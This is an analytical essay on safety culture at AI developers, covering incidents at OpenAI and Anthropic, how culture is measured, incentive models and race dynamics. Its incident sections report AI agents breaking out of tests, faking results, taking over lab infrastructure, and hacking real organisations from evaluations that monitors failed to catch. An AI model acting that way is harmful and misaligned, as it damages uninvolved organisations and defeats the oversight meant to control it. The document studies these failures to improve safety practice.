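According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. To find organisational causes, the researchers would also need to interview staff and read internal messages.

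OpenAI's planned remedies are mostly organisational. It is writing rules for how serious an event must be before staff escalate it, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In these cases, unlike Thiokol's engineers, they don't have to prove the danger first.

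### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests and stopped all of them the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The worst involved a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

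In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that had built and helped to run the tests. The model was told in each test that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open and neither company knew. Anthropic wrote that either company could have caught this by confirming before the tests that the environment was sealed, watching the logs during them, or reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards.

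The oldest of these three cases dated from April. In September Anthropic reported a fourth, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The January model had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up before it looked elsewhere, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anyone reading the transcript during the run would probably have noticed the problem.

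Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, is fairly critical of the company. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide drive to strengthen security, under way since early April, had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Staff generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of the transcripts after the event. The account calls the incidents a failure of operational security but maintains that Anthropic's internal security did not contribute to them. Both statements can be true only if checking a contractor's sandbox isn't part of internal security, and an assumption like that may well explain why the connection stayed open.

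By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, faster than it could vet them, and a backlog built up. Some of the environments rewarded cheating. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones for people to check, but the reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. In April the company froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for faults. The freeze shows that the company had some interest in safety, but Anthropic suspects that the faults it had missed contributed to the break-ins.

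Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were attacking a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, which it blamed on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed does trade off against accuracy, and Anthropic corrected itself in public. But the July version was more flattering, and it came with a list of ways in which Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's.

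The first item on that list was that Anthropic had found its incidents through a "proactive review". In a letter to Dario Amodei, Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the review had started only after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing Anthropic had told him suggested its own systems would have caught the break-ins. He also complained that the company hadn't answered his questions about whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic, who was responsible for reviewing the logs, and when staff had to report an incident to senior management.

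The fault began with an ordinary error, when Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a setting. It turned up in tests of four different models between January and the summer, although somebody could have tested the connection in minutes. It probably went unnoticed because each company trusted the arrangement and neither made it a particular person's job to check. That would mean the culture of verification was weak in this part of Anthropic, even though the company was working hard on security elsewhere. Irregular's contract, and any emails about who would confirm that the tests were sealed, would show whether the two companies had ever discussed it. METR is better placed to find out than it was in its earlier inquiry at OpenAI, because Anthropic has agreed that employees may share confidential information with it.

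### What a shared contractor implies

Irregular built all four of the evaluations that went wrong, so the failures had a common cause. If four different contractors had built them, it would have taken four separate misunderstandings for all of them to go wrong.

The problem could extend beyond one developer. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios, and a similar case has come up at Google. These cases alone don't show a common cause. But when several developers hire the same specialist, an error in its standard setup can affect all of them, and each may feel reassured because the others use it too. An outside tester's independence may improve its judgement of the model, but it doesn't ensure that the tester's network is isolated.

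Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the tasks can be solved, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor the test as it runs. It also promises to check its contractors more closely. Those checks matter more than the other requirements, because a contractor can honestly report that its sandbox is sealed and be mistaken.

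### Delays in telling the people affected

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday, although it was still trying to reach one when it published.

OpenAI was slower to disclose a breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government only some time after learning of the breach. A related complaint is that OpenAI chose not to disclose its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki and other websites until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

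A technical gap can explain why a company is slow to discover a breach, but it doesn't explain well why the company stays silent once it knows. Staff may have needed time to establish what the agents had done, or sent the news to the wrong office. Or people at OpenAI may have regarded a breach as the company's own business until they had to share it. The wiki case makes this last explanation somewhat more plausible. OpenAI was prompt with Hugging Face, but that is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because Hugging Face had already gone public and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, which left OpenAI little to keep quiet about.

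It is therefore reasonable to suspect that culture contributed to the delay in reporting the Medicare portal breach, but this is unproven. A dated record would go a long way towards settling the question if it showed when an employee first confirmed the breach, who heard about it, who decided when to call the government, and what they were waiting for. The delay was ordinary if engineers spent it working out the facts, but not if they already had the facts and managers spent it discussing publicity. OpenAI's August plan includes deciding who is in charge of notifying affected parties, "where appropriate", but the published version sets no deadline.

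### The dispute over iterative deployment

David Robinson argued in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic that iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures. Under this approach, a company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. Robinson also argued that OpenAI lacked staff from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

The first claim is hard to deny, because a company that relies on use to reveal faults will discover some of them through accidents. The important questions are how bad those accidents are and whether the company could have found the same faults with less harm. Learning from accidents was easy to justify when a chatbot's worst failures were rude or false answers, but it is much harder to justify when the failure is a break-in at another company that never agreed to the risk.

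OpenAI's August publications predate the essay, but they contain evidence that could be used to defend iterative deployment. The company's products had protections that its research environment lacked. In experiments after the attack, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Those protections may owe much to experience with real users. If so, iterative deployment had worked where OpenAI practised it. The attack also happened before any release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, so ending iterative deployment to the public wouldn't have prevented the attack.

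This defence is only partly convincing, because OpenAI was working in much the same way internally. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. It patched the holes it knew about and let the hacking tests resume two days later, without understanding what the agents had been doing. Robinson's objection applies better to that decision than to the launch of a chatbot. OpenAI has conceded part of the point. It calls the attack a "warning shot", accepts that it should never have happened, and now talks about slowing the development of new abilities when safeguards need to catch up.

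The missing specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power couldn't have told OpenAI about unknown flaws in JFrog's software, and probably nobody in aviation has met a group of agents that recruits its neighbours. Their industries also learned from disasters, as nuclear power did from Chernobyl. But they have long experience of near misses, and it is a serious near miss when the agents under test take over part of the system. Someone with that background would likely have wanted to know why it happened before approving a restart. They would also have recognised much of what OpenAI promised in August, such as severity levels and named people who can stop or restart the work. This supports Robinson, although expertise alone wasn't enough at Thiokol.

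Outsiders could check whether OpenAI's staff follow the 30-minute rule if the company published how long they took to pause a run after each severe alert, and how often they let the run continue. Those figures would make it easier to tell whether staff still behave as they did in June.

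## Whether safety culture can be measured and whether it predicts accidents

People usually measure an organisation's safety culture by surveying its staff, sending in experts to observe them, or scoring the organisation's own documents. The best evidence that culture predicts accidents comes from worker surveys, but outsiders mostly have document-based scores for AI companies. Response times to alerts would show outsiders only one habit of a company's staff.

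### Asking, watching and reading

In a safety climate survey, staff rate how far they agree with statements such as "My manager would back me if I stopped a job," and researchers average the answers by team or site. The survey is cheap, and anyone can repeat it a year later to look for a change. But it works only if people answer honestly, and staff who fear their managers may not trust a promise of anonymity.

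Expert inspection takes longer. When the IAEA assesses the culture at a nuclear plant, reviewers read documents, hand out a questionnaire, interview staff, hold group discussions and watch people at work. They describe the culture they find before comparing it with the agency's standards, so that the standards don't bias what they notice. Several kinds of evidence help because a worker who ticks "agree" on a form may tell an interviewer something different. The drawbacks are that a second team might reach a different conclusion and that the plant has to let the reviewers in. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is probably METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI, but METR was studying the agents, not the staff.

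People who rate AI companies often score documents because doing so requires no access to the company. It is also the method furthest removed from what staff do.

### What surveys of workers predict

Michael Christian and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of 90 studies. They distinguished one worker's own view of the safety climate from the shared view of a team. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of about −0.39 between a team's climate and its accidents and injuries, but only about −0.14 for an individual's view. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one, with the minus sign meaning that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.)

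A correlation of −0.39 is respectable for workplace research, but too weak to predict injuries reliably. If two teams were picked at random, the one with the better safety climate would have fewer injuries about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two individuals, the figure would be about 54%. These percentages are rough because they assume bell-shaped distributions, which injuries don't really follow.

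In *Safety at Work* (2011), Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 people to study how job demands and the help workers receive affect safety, partly through burnout. The demands that mattered most differed between industries, but a supportive environment, which in their analysis included safety climate, mattered consistently across them. This makes it a little more likely that climate matters in AI companies too, although the workers came from fields such as construction and health care, where the person who makes the mistake is often the one who gets hurt.

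Both analyses have the weaknesses of the studies they include. In many of these studies, the same workers describe the climate and report their own injuries, so someone who is fed up with the job may give gloomy answers to both questions. Injuries can also lower climate scores, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt think less of their employer's attitude to safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the two directions and found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted injuries. This means that part of the correlation comes from staff reacting to accidents that have already happened, though climate may still be useful as a warning.

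The bigger problem for AI is that these studies count common injuries, such as falls and cuts, whereas frontier developers mostly worry about disasters, which are too rare to study the same way. Suppose a poor safety culture doubles a company's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Over ten years, five companies with good cultures would have an average of 0.5 catastrophes in total, and five with poor cultures would have 1. A researcher could learn almost nothing about the effect of culture from a difference that small.

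Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared a safety culture survey of 2,876 staff at American nuclear plants with measures of how well the plants were running. Plants with better survey results tended to perform better. But the study measured ordinary operation, so its results apply to disasters only if well-run plants are also less likely to have them.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's injury rate had been falling and reached its lowest recorded level in 2004, although three workers died there that year.

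An independent panel set up by BP and chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported on the company's five American refineries in January 2007. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling its major hazards. Engineers treat these as separate problems. Handrails, gloves and reminders to watch one's step reduce everyday injuries. Preventing an explosion depends on maintenance, working alarms and sound design, and a plant can neglect all of these for years without causing any everyday injuries. The better indicator at Texas City was the vent system, which on at least eight occasions in the previous decade had released flammable vapour that happened not to cause a disaster.

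A survey of more than a thousand workers did pick up the danger. The refinery's manager had brought in consultants in late 2004 to question them, and in January 2005, two months before the explosion, the consultants reported that they had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real. Workers can know about dangers that official statistics don't show, and a survey can reveal them, but managers then have to act quickly.

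An AI company could easily repeat BP's mistake. It can count how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests, or how many ways around its filters it has blocked. Both figures could improve every month while its test sandboxes stayed connected to the internet.

### Scoring what companies write

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a fair amount of detail with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

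Three of the criteria are about culture. "Tone from the top" is whether leaders commit themselves to managing risk, "risk culture" is whether concern about risk is part of people's daily work, and "speak-up culture" is whether staff can safely report problems. The results for eight of the companies were:

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
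| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, and seven scored that low on speak-up culture. NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture because its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of trouble. These are concrete activities that an inspector could check, for example by asking when the last drill took place.

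Some of the other marks are less convincing as measures of culture. Elon Musk's xAI got 50% partly because it said it might survey its employees about important future developments in AI, which isn't a question about safety at xAI. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, shares the top mark for speaking up. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did the work, had helped write G42's framework. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it.

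Culture hardly affects the total marks. It counts for 10% of the governance mark, which counts for a quarter of the total, so a company that went from 0% to 100% on all three culture criteria would gain 2.5 percentage points overall.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it writes down, or less. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, despite a promise in its framework to share such results. They also score only whether a company has described a process, not how good the process is.

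Scoring of this kind can reward companies for how their documents are worded rather than for their safety culture. The quickest way to raise a score is to rewrite the document, but an evaluator who is afraid to give her manager bad news will be just as afraid after the company adds a paragraph on open communication. Legal caution could also lower a company's score. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

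### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their policies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged them. The experts could weigh the 37 indicators however they liked, and not all of them graded every area. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

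For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, failed.

These grades cover a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and what the institute calls its reporting culture. To assess reporting culture, the experts looked at what happened to employees who raised concerns, whether the company made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, how its leaders talked about dissent, and whether people had left over safety. This evidence reflects behaviour much more directly than anything in a framework. The experts concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their written policies.

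Still, an outsider can easily misread such a record. The institute counts it in a company's favour if little safety information leaks to the public, reasoning that the company is dealing with problems internally, but frightened staff also leak little. The experts disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, where nobody had reported retaliation but very little information was available.

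The two sets of scores agree about Anthropic but disagree sharply about xAI, which had the second-best culture average of the twelve frameworks and failed the institute's governance grade. The institute graded xAI later and on more subjects, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but someone choosing an employer or a supplier would draw opposite conclusions from them. Scores can also depend heavily on the rater's sources. Google DeepMind got 0% for speaking up because its framework doesn't mention the subject, while the Future of Life Institute, which had Google's answers to its questionnaire, gave Google's whistleblowing policy 5.6 out of 10, close to Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4.

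The events of 2026 also provide a small test of the Index. Its evidence stopped about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts had given OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade any company received in that area, and two of them singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks. The attack came out of this kind of testing. The raters couldn't have known about Claude's break-ins, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them yet. A C+ isn't high praise, though, and the institute had also told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before using it widely there, rather than afterwards. That was sensible advice, and it addressed a problem fairly close to what went wrong. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" safety culture.

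### What an outsider could check instead

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed requiring developers of high-risk AI to prove to a regulator that their risks are acceptably low, and said that safety culture could be part of the evidence. A regulator that accepted such evidence would want facts that a company can't change by editing a policy. Four kinds of facts look promising, though each can mislead.

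One possible measure is the number of near misses that staff report, such as an agent that gets out of its sandbox but reaches nothing important. Wasil and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's remark that the damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights were "warnings that something is wrong", and that surviving them was no guarantee for the next flight. A low count may mean that little goes wrong or that people keep quiet. The Baker panel thought BP's refineries were probably under-reporting their near misses. The count ought to rise in a company that has just started to take reporting seriously. The share of incidents that a company's own monitoring caught as they happened would be more informative. Such monitoring caught neither the Hugging Face attack nor any of Anthropic's four break-ins in progress.

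The time from alert to action is easier to verify, because computers record when an alert went off and when somebody stopped the run. An average would hide the cases that matter, so a company should also report its slowest responses. It would have to include alerts that staff reviewed and dismissed. Carelessly compiled statistics would count OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue as a prompt response. Each month, a second person could review a sample of dismissed alerts and count how many of the alerts were right.

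Delayed launches show that a company will give up some revenue for safety, if safety was the reason for the delay. Companies also delay products that aren't ready, and safety is a more flattering reason to give. The claim is more believable if the company names the test result that caused the delay and says what it changed before release. A dozen launches without a delay is a bad sign but not proof, since the company may have scheduled plenty of time for testing.

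The last measure is how often executives overrule a safety finding. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's framework allows its leaders to decide without the group. OpenAI could publish how many times they have done so, and why. A count of zero would be the hardest to interpret, because advisers who expect to be overruled may stop objecting. For example, NASA never formally overruled Morton Thiokol's advice about *Challenger*, because Thiokol withdrew it. A useful record would therefore have to include the engineers' first advice as well as the final version.

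Outsiders would need someone independent to check these figures against the company's logs and emails. The figures are still better evidence than a policy, because a company that had changed nothing would have to falsify records to look good, not just choose its words.

### Staff surveys

The Future of Life Institute considers it best practice for reporting culture to hold at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No frontier developer appears to have published a staff survey on safety climate, though some may run them privately. Anthropic published a survey of its engineers, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), but it covered how they use Claude at work.

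Some Anthropic employees might answer a published survey more favourably than a private one, because they hold shares in the company and a bad result could lower the share price. The surveys in the meta-analyses mostly didn't have this problem. An outside organisation could reduce the temptation by running the survey every year and publishing every result, which would at least stop managers from releasing only the good ones.

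It should also publish the results by team, where teams are large enough to protect anonymity. In a company of 1,000 people, 70% agreement leaves 300 who don't agree, and they could include all 50 people who test models for dangerous abilities. As Schein would have expected, readers would then learn very little from the company average about the people whose warnings matter most.

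## Why measured targets and competition draw effort away from safety

An engineer who cares about safety and isn't afraid to say so may still neglect it if her pay and promotion depend on something else. Managers can unintentionally cause this across a whole company by rewarding what they can count.

### The multitask problem

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) open *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the example of schoolteachers. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably work harder on whatever the test covers. But they will take some of that effort away from things it doesn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. One geography teacher in South Carolina even gave her pupils answers to the statewide test.

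This is the multitask problem, in which rewarding the part of a job that managers can measure draws effort from the part they can't. Staff at an AI developer are in much the same position as the teachers. Their manager can see how many features they shipped and whether they met the deadline, but not what dangerous behaviour they would have found with another week of testing.

A company that can't measure safety work can't pay for it directly, but it can pay less for output that competes with it for employees' effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that in an extreme case the best bonus is zero. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes remodelling on time but can't measure his attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If both kinds of effort tire the builder equally, any bonus for speed, however small, will lead him to put all his effort into speed. The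 owner does better to pay a fixed wage and rely on the builder's willingness to do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this explained why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial building contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

Most jobs are less extreme, because the two kinds of effort compete only partly. The best bonus rate is then

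b = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·v·(C11 − C12²/C22))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | The bonus for each unit of measured output |
| B1 | What a little more effort on output is worth to the company |
| B2 | What a little more effort on safety is worth to the company |
| C11 | How quickly effort on output gets harder for staff as they do more of it |
| C22 | The same for effort on safety |
| C12 | How much harder each kind of effort makes the other |
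| r | How much staff dislike uncertain pay |
| v | The variance of measured output that comes from luck or bad measurement |

The fraction C12/C22 is the amount of safety effort that staff withdraw for each unit of output effort they add. The numerator is therefore the company's gain from more output minus its loss in safety. The denominator lowers the bonus because a bonus makes pay depend partly on luck, and staff want compensation for that.

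### A worked example

Suppose safety effort is worth 1.5 times as much as output effort, so B1 = 1 and B2 = 1.5. Let C11 = C22 = 1, C12 = 0.5 and r·v = 1. The numerator is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the denominator is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, so the best rate is about 0.14.

A company that forgot about safety would treat output as its employees' only task. The formula for a single task is B1/(1 + r·v·C11), so it would set a rate of 0.5. The table compares the results, with total surplus meaning the combined gain to the company and its staff compared with paying no bonus:

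| Bonus rate | Change in output effort | Change in safety effort | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14, the best rate | +0.19 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.5, set by a company that forgets safety | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.125 |

At a rate of 0.5, the company gains 0.67 from extra output and loses 0.5 from neglected safety. The remaining 0.17 only just covers the extra work, and the uncertainty in people's pay costs another 0.125, so the company would have done better to pay no bonus. Any rate above about 0.29 is worse than none in this example, and if safety effort were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the best rate would be zero.

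Safety effort can be negative in this calculation because zero is the amount staff would give unpaid. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy their work up to a point, and that teachers would teach some creative thinking without any reward for it. Economists can usually ignore this unpaid effort when a job has only one task, because it doesn't change the best bonus. It matters a great deal when there are two tasks, because a bonus for one can reduce the effort staff would have given the other unpaid. Managers might not notice the loss for some time, since the figure they watch has gone up.

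These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for an AI company. Holmstrom and Milgrom also thought their mathematics best suited to piece rates and commissions, and admitted applying it more broadly. Much of the pressure on AI staff comes from promotion, praise and the share price, which have no single rate to set. The formula is more useful for showing that the argument depends largely on C12 than for calculating an actual bonus rate. If work on output makes safety work easier, C12 is negative. For instance, when engineers build good logs to fix bugs faster, the monitoring team can use those logs too. If C12 is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the best bonus rate rises from 0.14 to 1.

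Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, who earns a bonus, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, who earns a salary. They also found that each task should belong to just one person. Anthropic and Irregular seem to have broken this rule when neither made anyone responsible for checking that their tests were sealed. An AI developer can separate its evaluators from its product teams fairly easily, but whoever decides whether to release the model still has to weigh easily measured revenue against a risk that is hard to measure.

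### Drifting towards the limit

Safety can also decline in a company that pays no bonuses, without anyone deciding to take a risk. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, tried to explain how in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond one edge, the work costs so much that the company fails; beyond another, the staff can't cope with the workload; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

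People have a lot of freedom inside these edges because no set of instructions covers everything, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following their rules to the letter. People try small variations in their work all the time, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers encourage the cheaper variations, and staff keep the ones that save them effort. Both push the work away from the first two edges and so towards the limit of safe operation.

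People get plenty of warning as they approach the limits of budget and workload, since costs show up in the accounts and overwork makes people tired. They may get no warning near the limit of safety, especially in a system with several defences, because skipping one has no visible effect while the others hold. Defences therefore tend to decay under cost pressure, and whether one person's shortcut is safe comes to depend on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere.

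Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident back through decisions in several organisations. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, trucks came aboard with excess loads, and the ferry sometimes carried too many passengers. The operating company had moved it from the Calais route to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different and the crew had to change how they docked. The company was also pressing the crew to keep to schedule. The people who made these decisions were trying to do their own jobs efficiently and couldn't see how the decisions would combine. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided their mistake that day, something else would probably have set off an accident later.

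Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* decision explains how departures from a design come to look normal. Rasmussen offers a reason why these departures mostly tend toward less caution. If they had been random, the shuttle's managers would have become more cautious about as often as they became less cautious.

The same could happen at an AI company. In a hypothetical case, the evaluators shorten a test because they expect the filters to catch misuse. The filter team accepts more misses because the monitoring team reads the logs, and the monitoring team reads fewer logs because the evaluators found nothing alarming. Each team saves money for a reason that seems good, but relies on protection that another team is reducing.

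Rasmussen wasn't optimistic about the usual remedies. When engineers widen the margin of safety, people tend to adapt and use it up. Campaigns for a better safety culture help only while they last, so they have to continue indefinitely. He preferred to mark the limit of safe operation clearly and give people practice at working near it. Capability thresholds are an attempt to mark such a limit for AI. They are rougher than a ferry's load limit because developers are still learning which abilities are dangerous, and every new model may have different ones.

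His account is hard to test, though. Like Kroll and colleagues, he relied on famous disasters, so he couldn't say how fast organisations usually drift, or how many notice in time and correct it. His account describes well how cost pressure can weaken a company's defences, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

### Racing against rivals

The cost and deadline pressure that Rasmussen describes often comes from competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to work out how much safety several teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

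Each team gets a random ability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions does.

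Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When there are n teams and nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s·e, so the team's expected gain is s·e·ε/µ. The team loses from the cut only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case its AI is more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

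This shows why a crowded race is more dangerous. With more teams, each one is less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness, but it gains just as much ground by being careless. The risk also depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for e = 1 and µ = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own ability only | 33% | 67% |
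| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

When all the teams know one another's ability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. When teams know only their own ability, strong teams take more precautions than weak ones. In that case, adding teams can reduce the danger if ability matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to come first among many. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

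Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. If five teams know only their own ability and µ is 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67% to 44%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams and building trust between them. They also considered keeping abilities secret, but noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. AI companies are probably closest to the case in which everyone's ability is known, since their benchmark ranks are public. However, the result about information doesn't always hold, because when µ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's ability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

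The model's least convincing assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, pointed out that an AI may need some safety precautions to work well in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that punished carelessness would change teams' incentives considerably.

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed one race with one winner. Frontier developers release new models every few months and share a growing market, so a company that comes second can keep selling and try again, which should make losing less frightening. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their own AI is, which could lead it to understate the risk. Real companies have to guess, and the most optimistic company has the least reason to slow down. The model's percentages aren't forecasts, because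 it assumes that a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Still, under most plausible assumptions, a close rival seems likely to make a company less willing to wait, unless the company expects its precautions to attract customers.

### Financial pressure and workplace injuries

Nobody can measure how these pressures affect the chance of an AI disaster, but economists have tested whether financial pressure makes ordinary workplaces more dangerous. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied American companies under pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Investors can react sharply to a narrow miss. eBay's shares fell 22% after its quarterly profit came in one cent a share below the forecast, as the two researchers note in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

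Researchers compared companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more. The first group is more likely to have strained to reach the forecast. The injury figures came from reports that workplaces made to the American safety regulator between 2002 and 2011. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly reports from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The typical workplace in the first group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in the second. After the researchers allowed for other differences, the gap was between 5% and 15%.

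Looking for the reasons, the researchers found that injuries were higher where these companies got more output from each worker and where they cut discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and supervision. Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so this is only indirect evidence that they cut safety spending. The pressure also wasn't assigned at random, and companies that just meet forecasts may differ in ways the researchers couldn't see. But general financial weakness is a poor explanation, because companies that missed their forecasts badly didn't have the same problem.

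Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied how a shortage of money, rather than a target, affects workplace injuries. They matched government injury surveys from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 listed companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, equal to about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. These figures compare each workplace with itself over time, so they don't simply reflect heavily indebted companies doing more dangerous work. Later debt didn't predict earlier injuries, so it's less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

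Cohn and Wardlaw warned that this still wasn't strong evidence of cause and effect. They therefore examined three events that suddenly gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In late 2007 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due soon.
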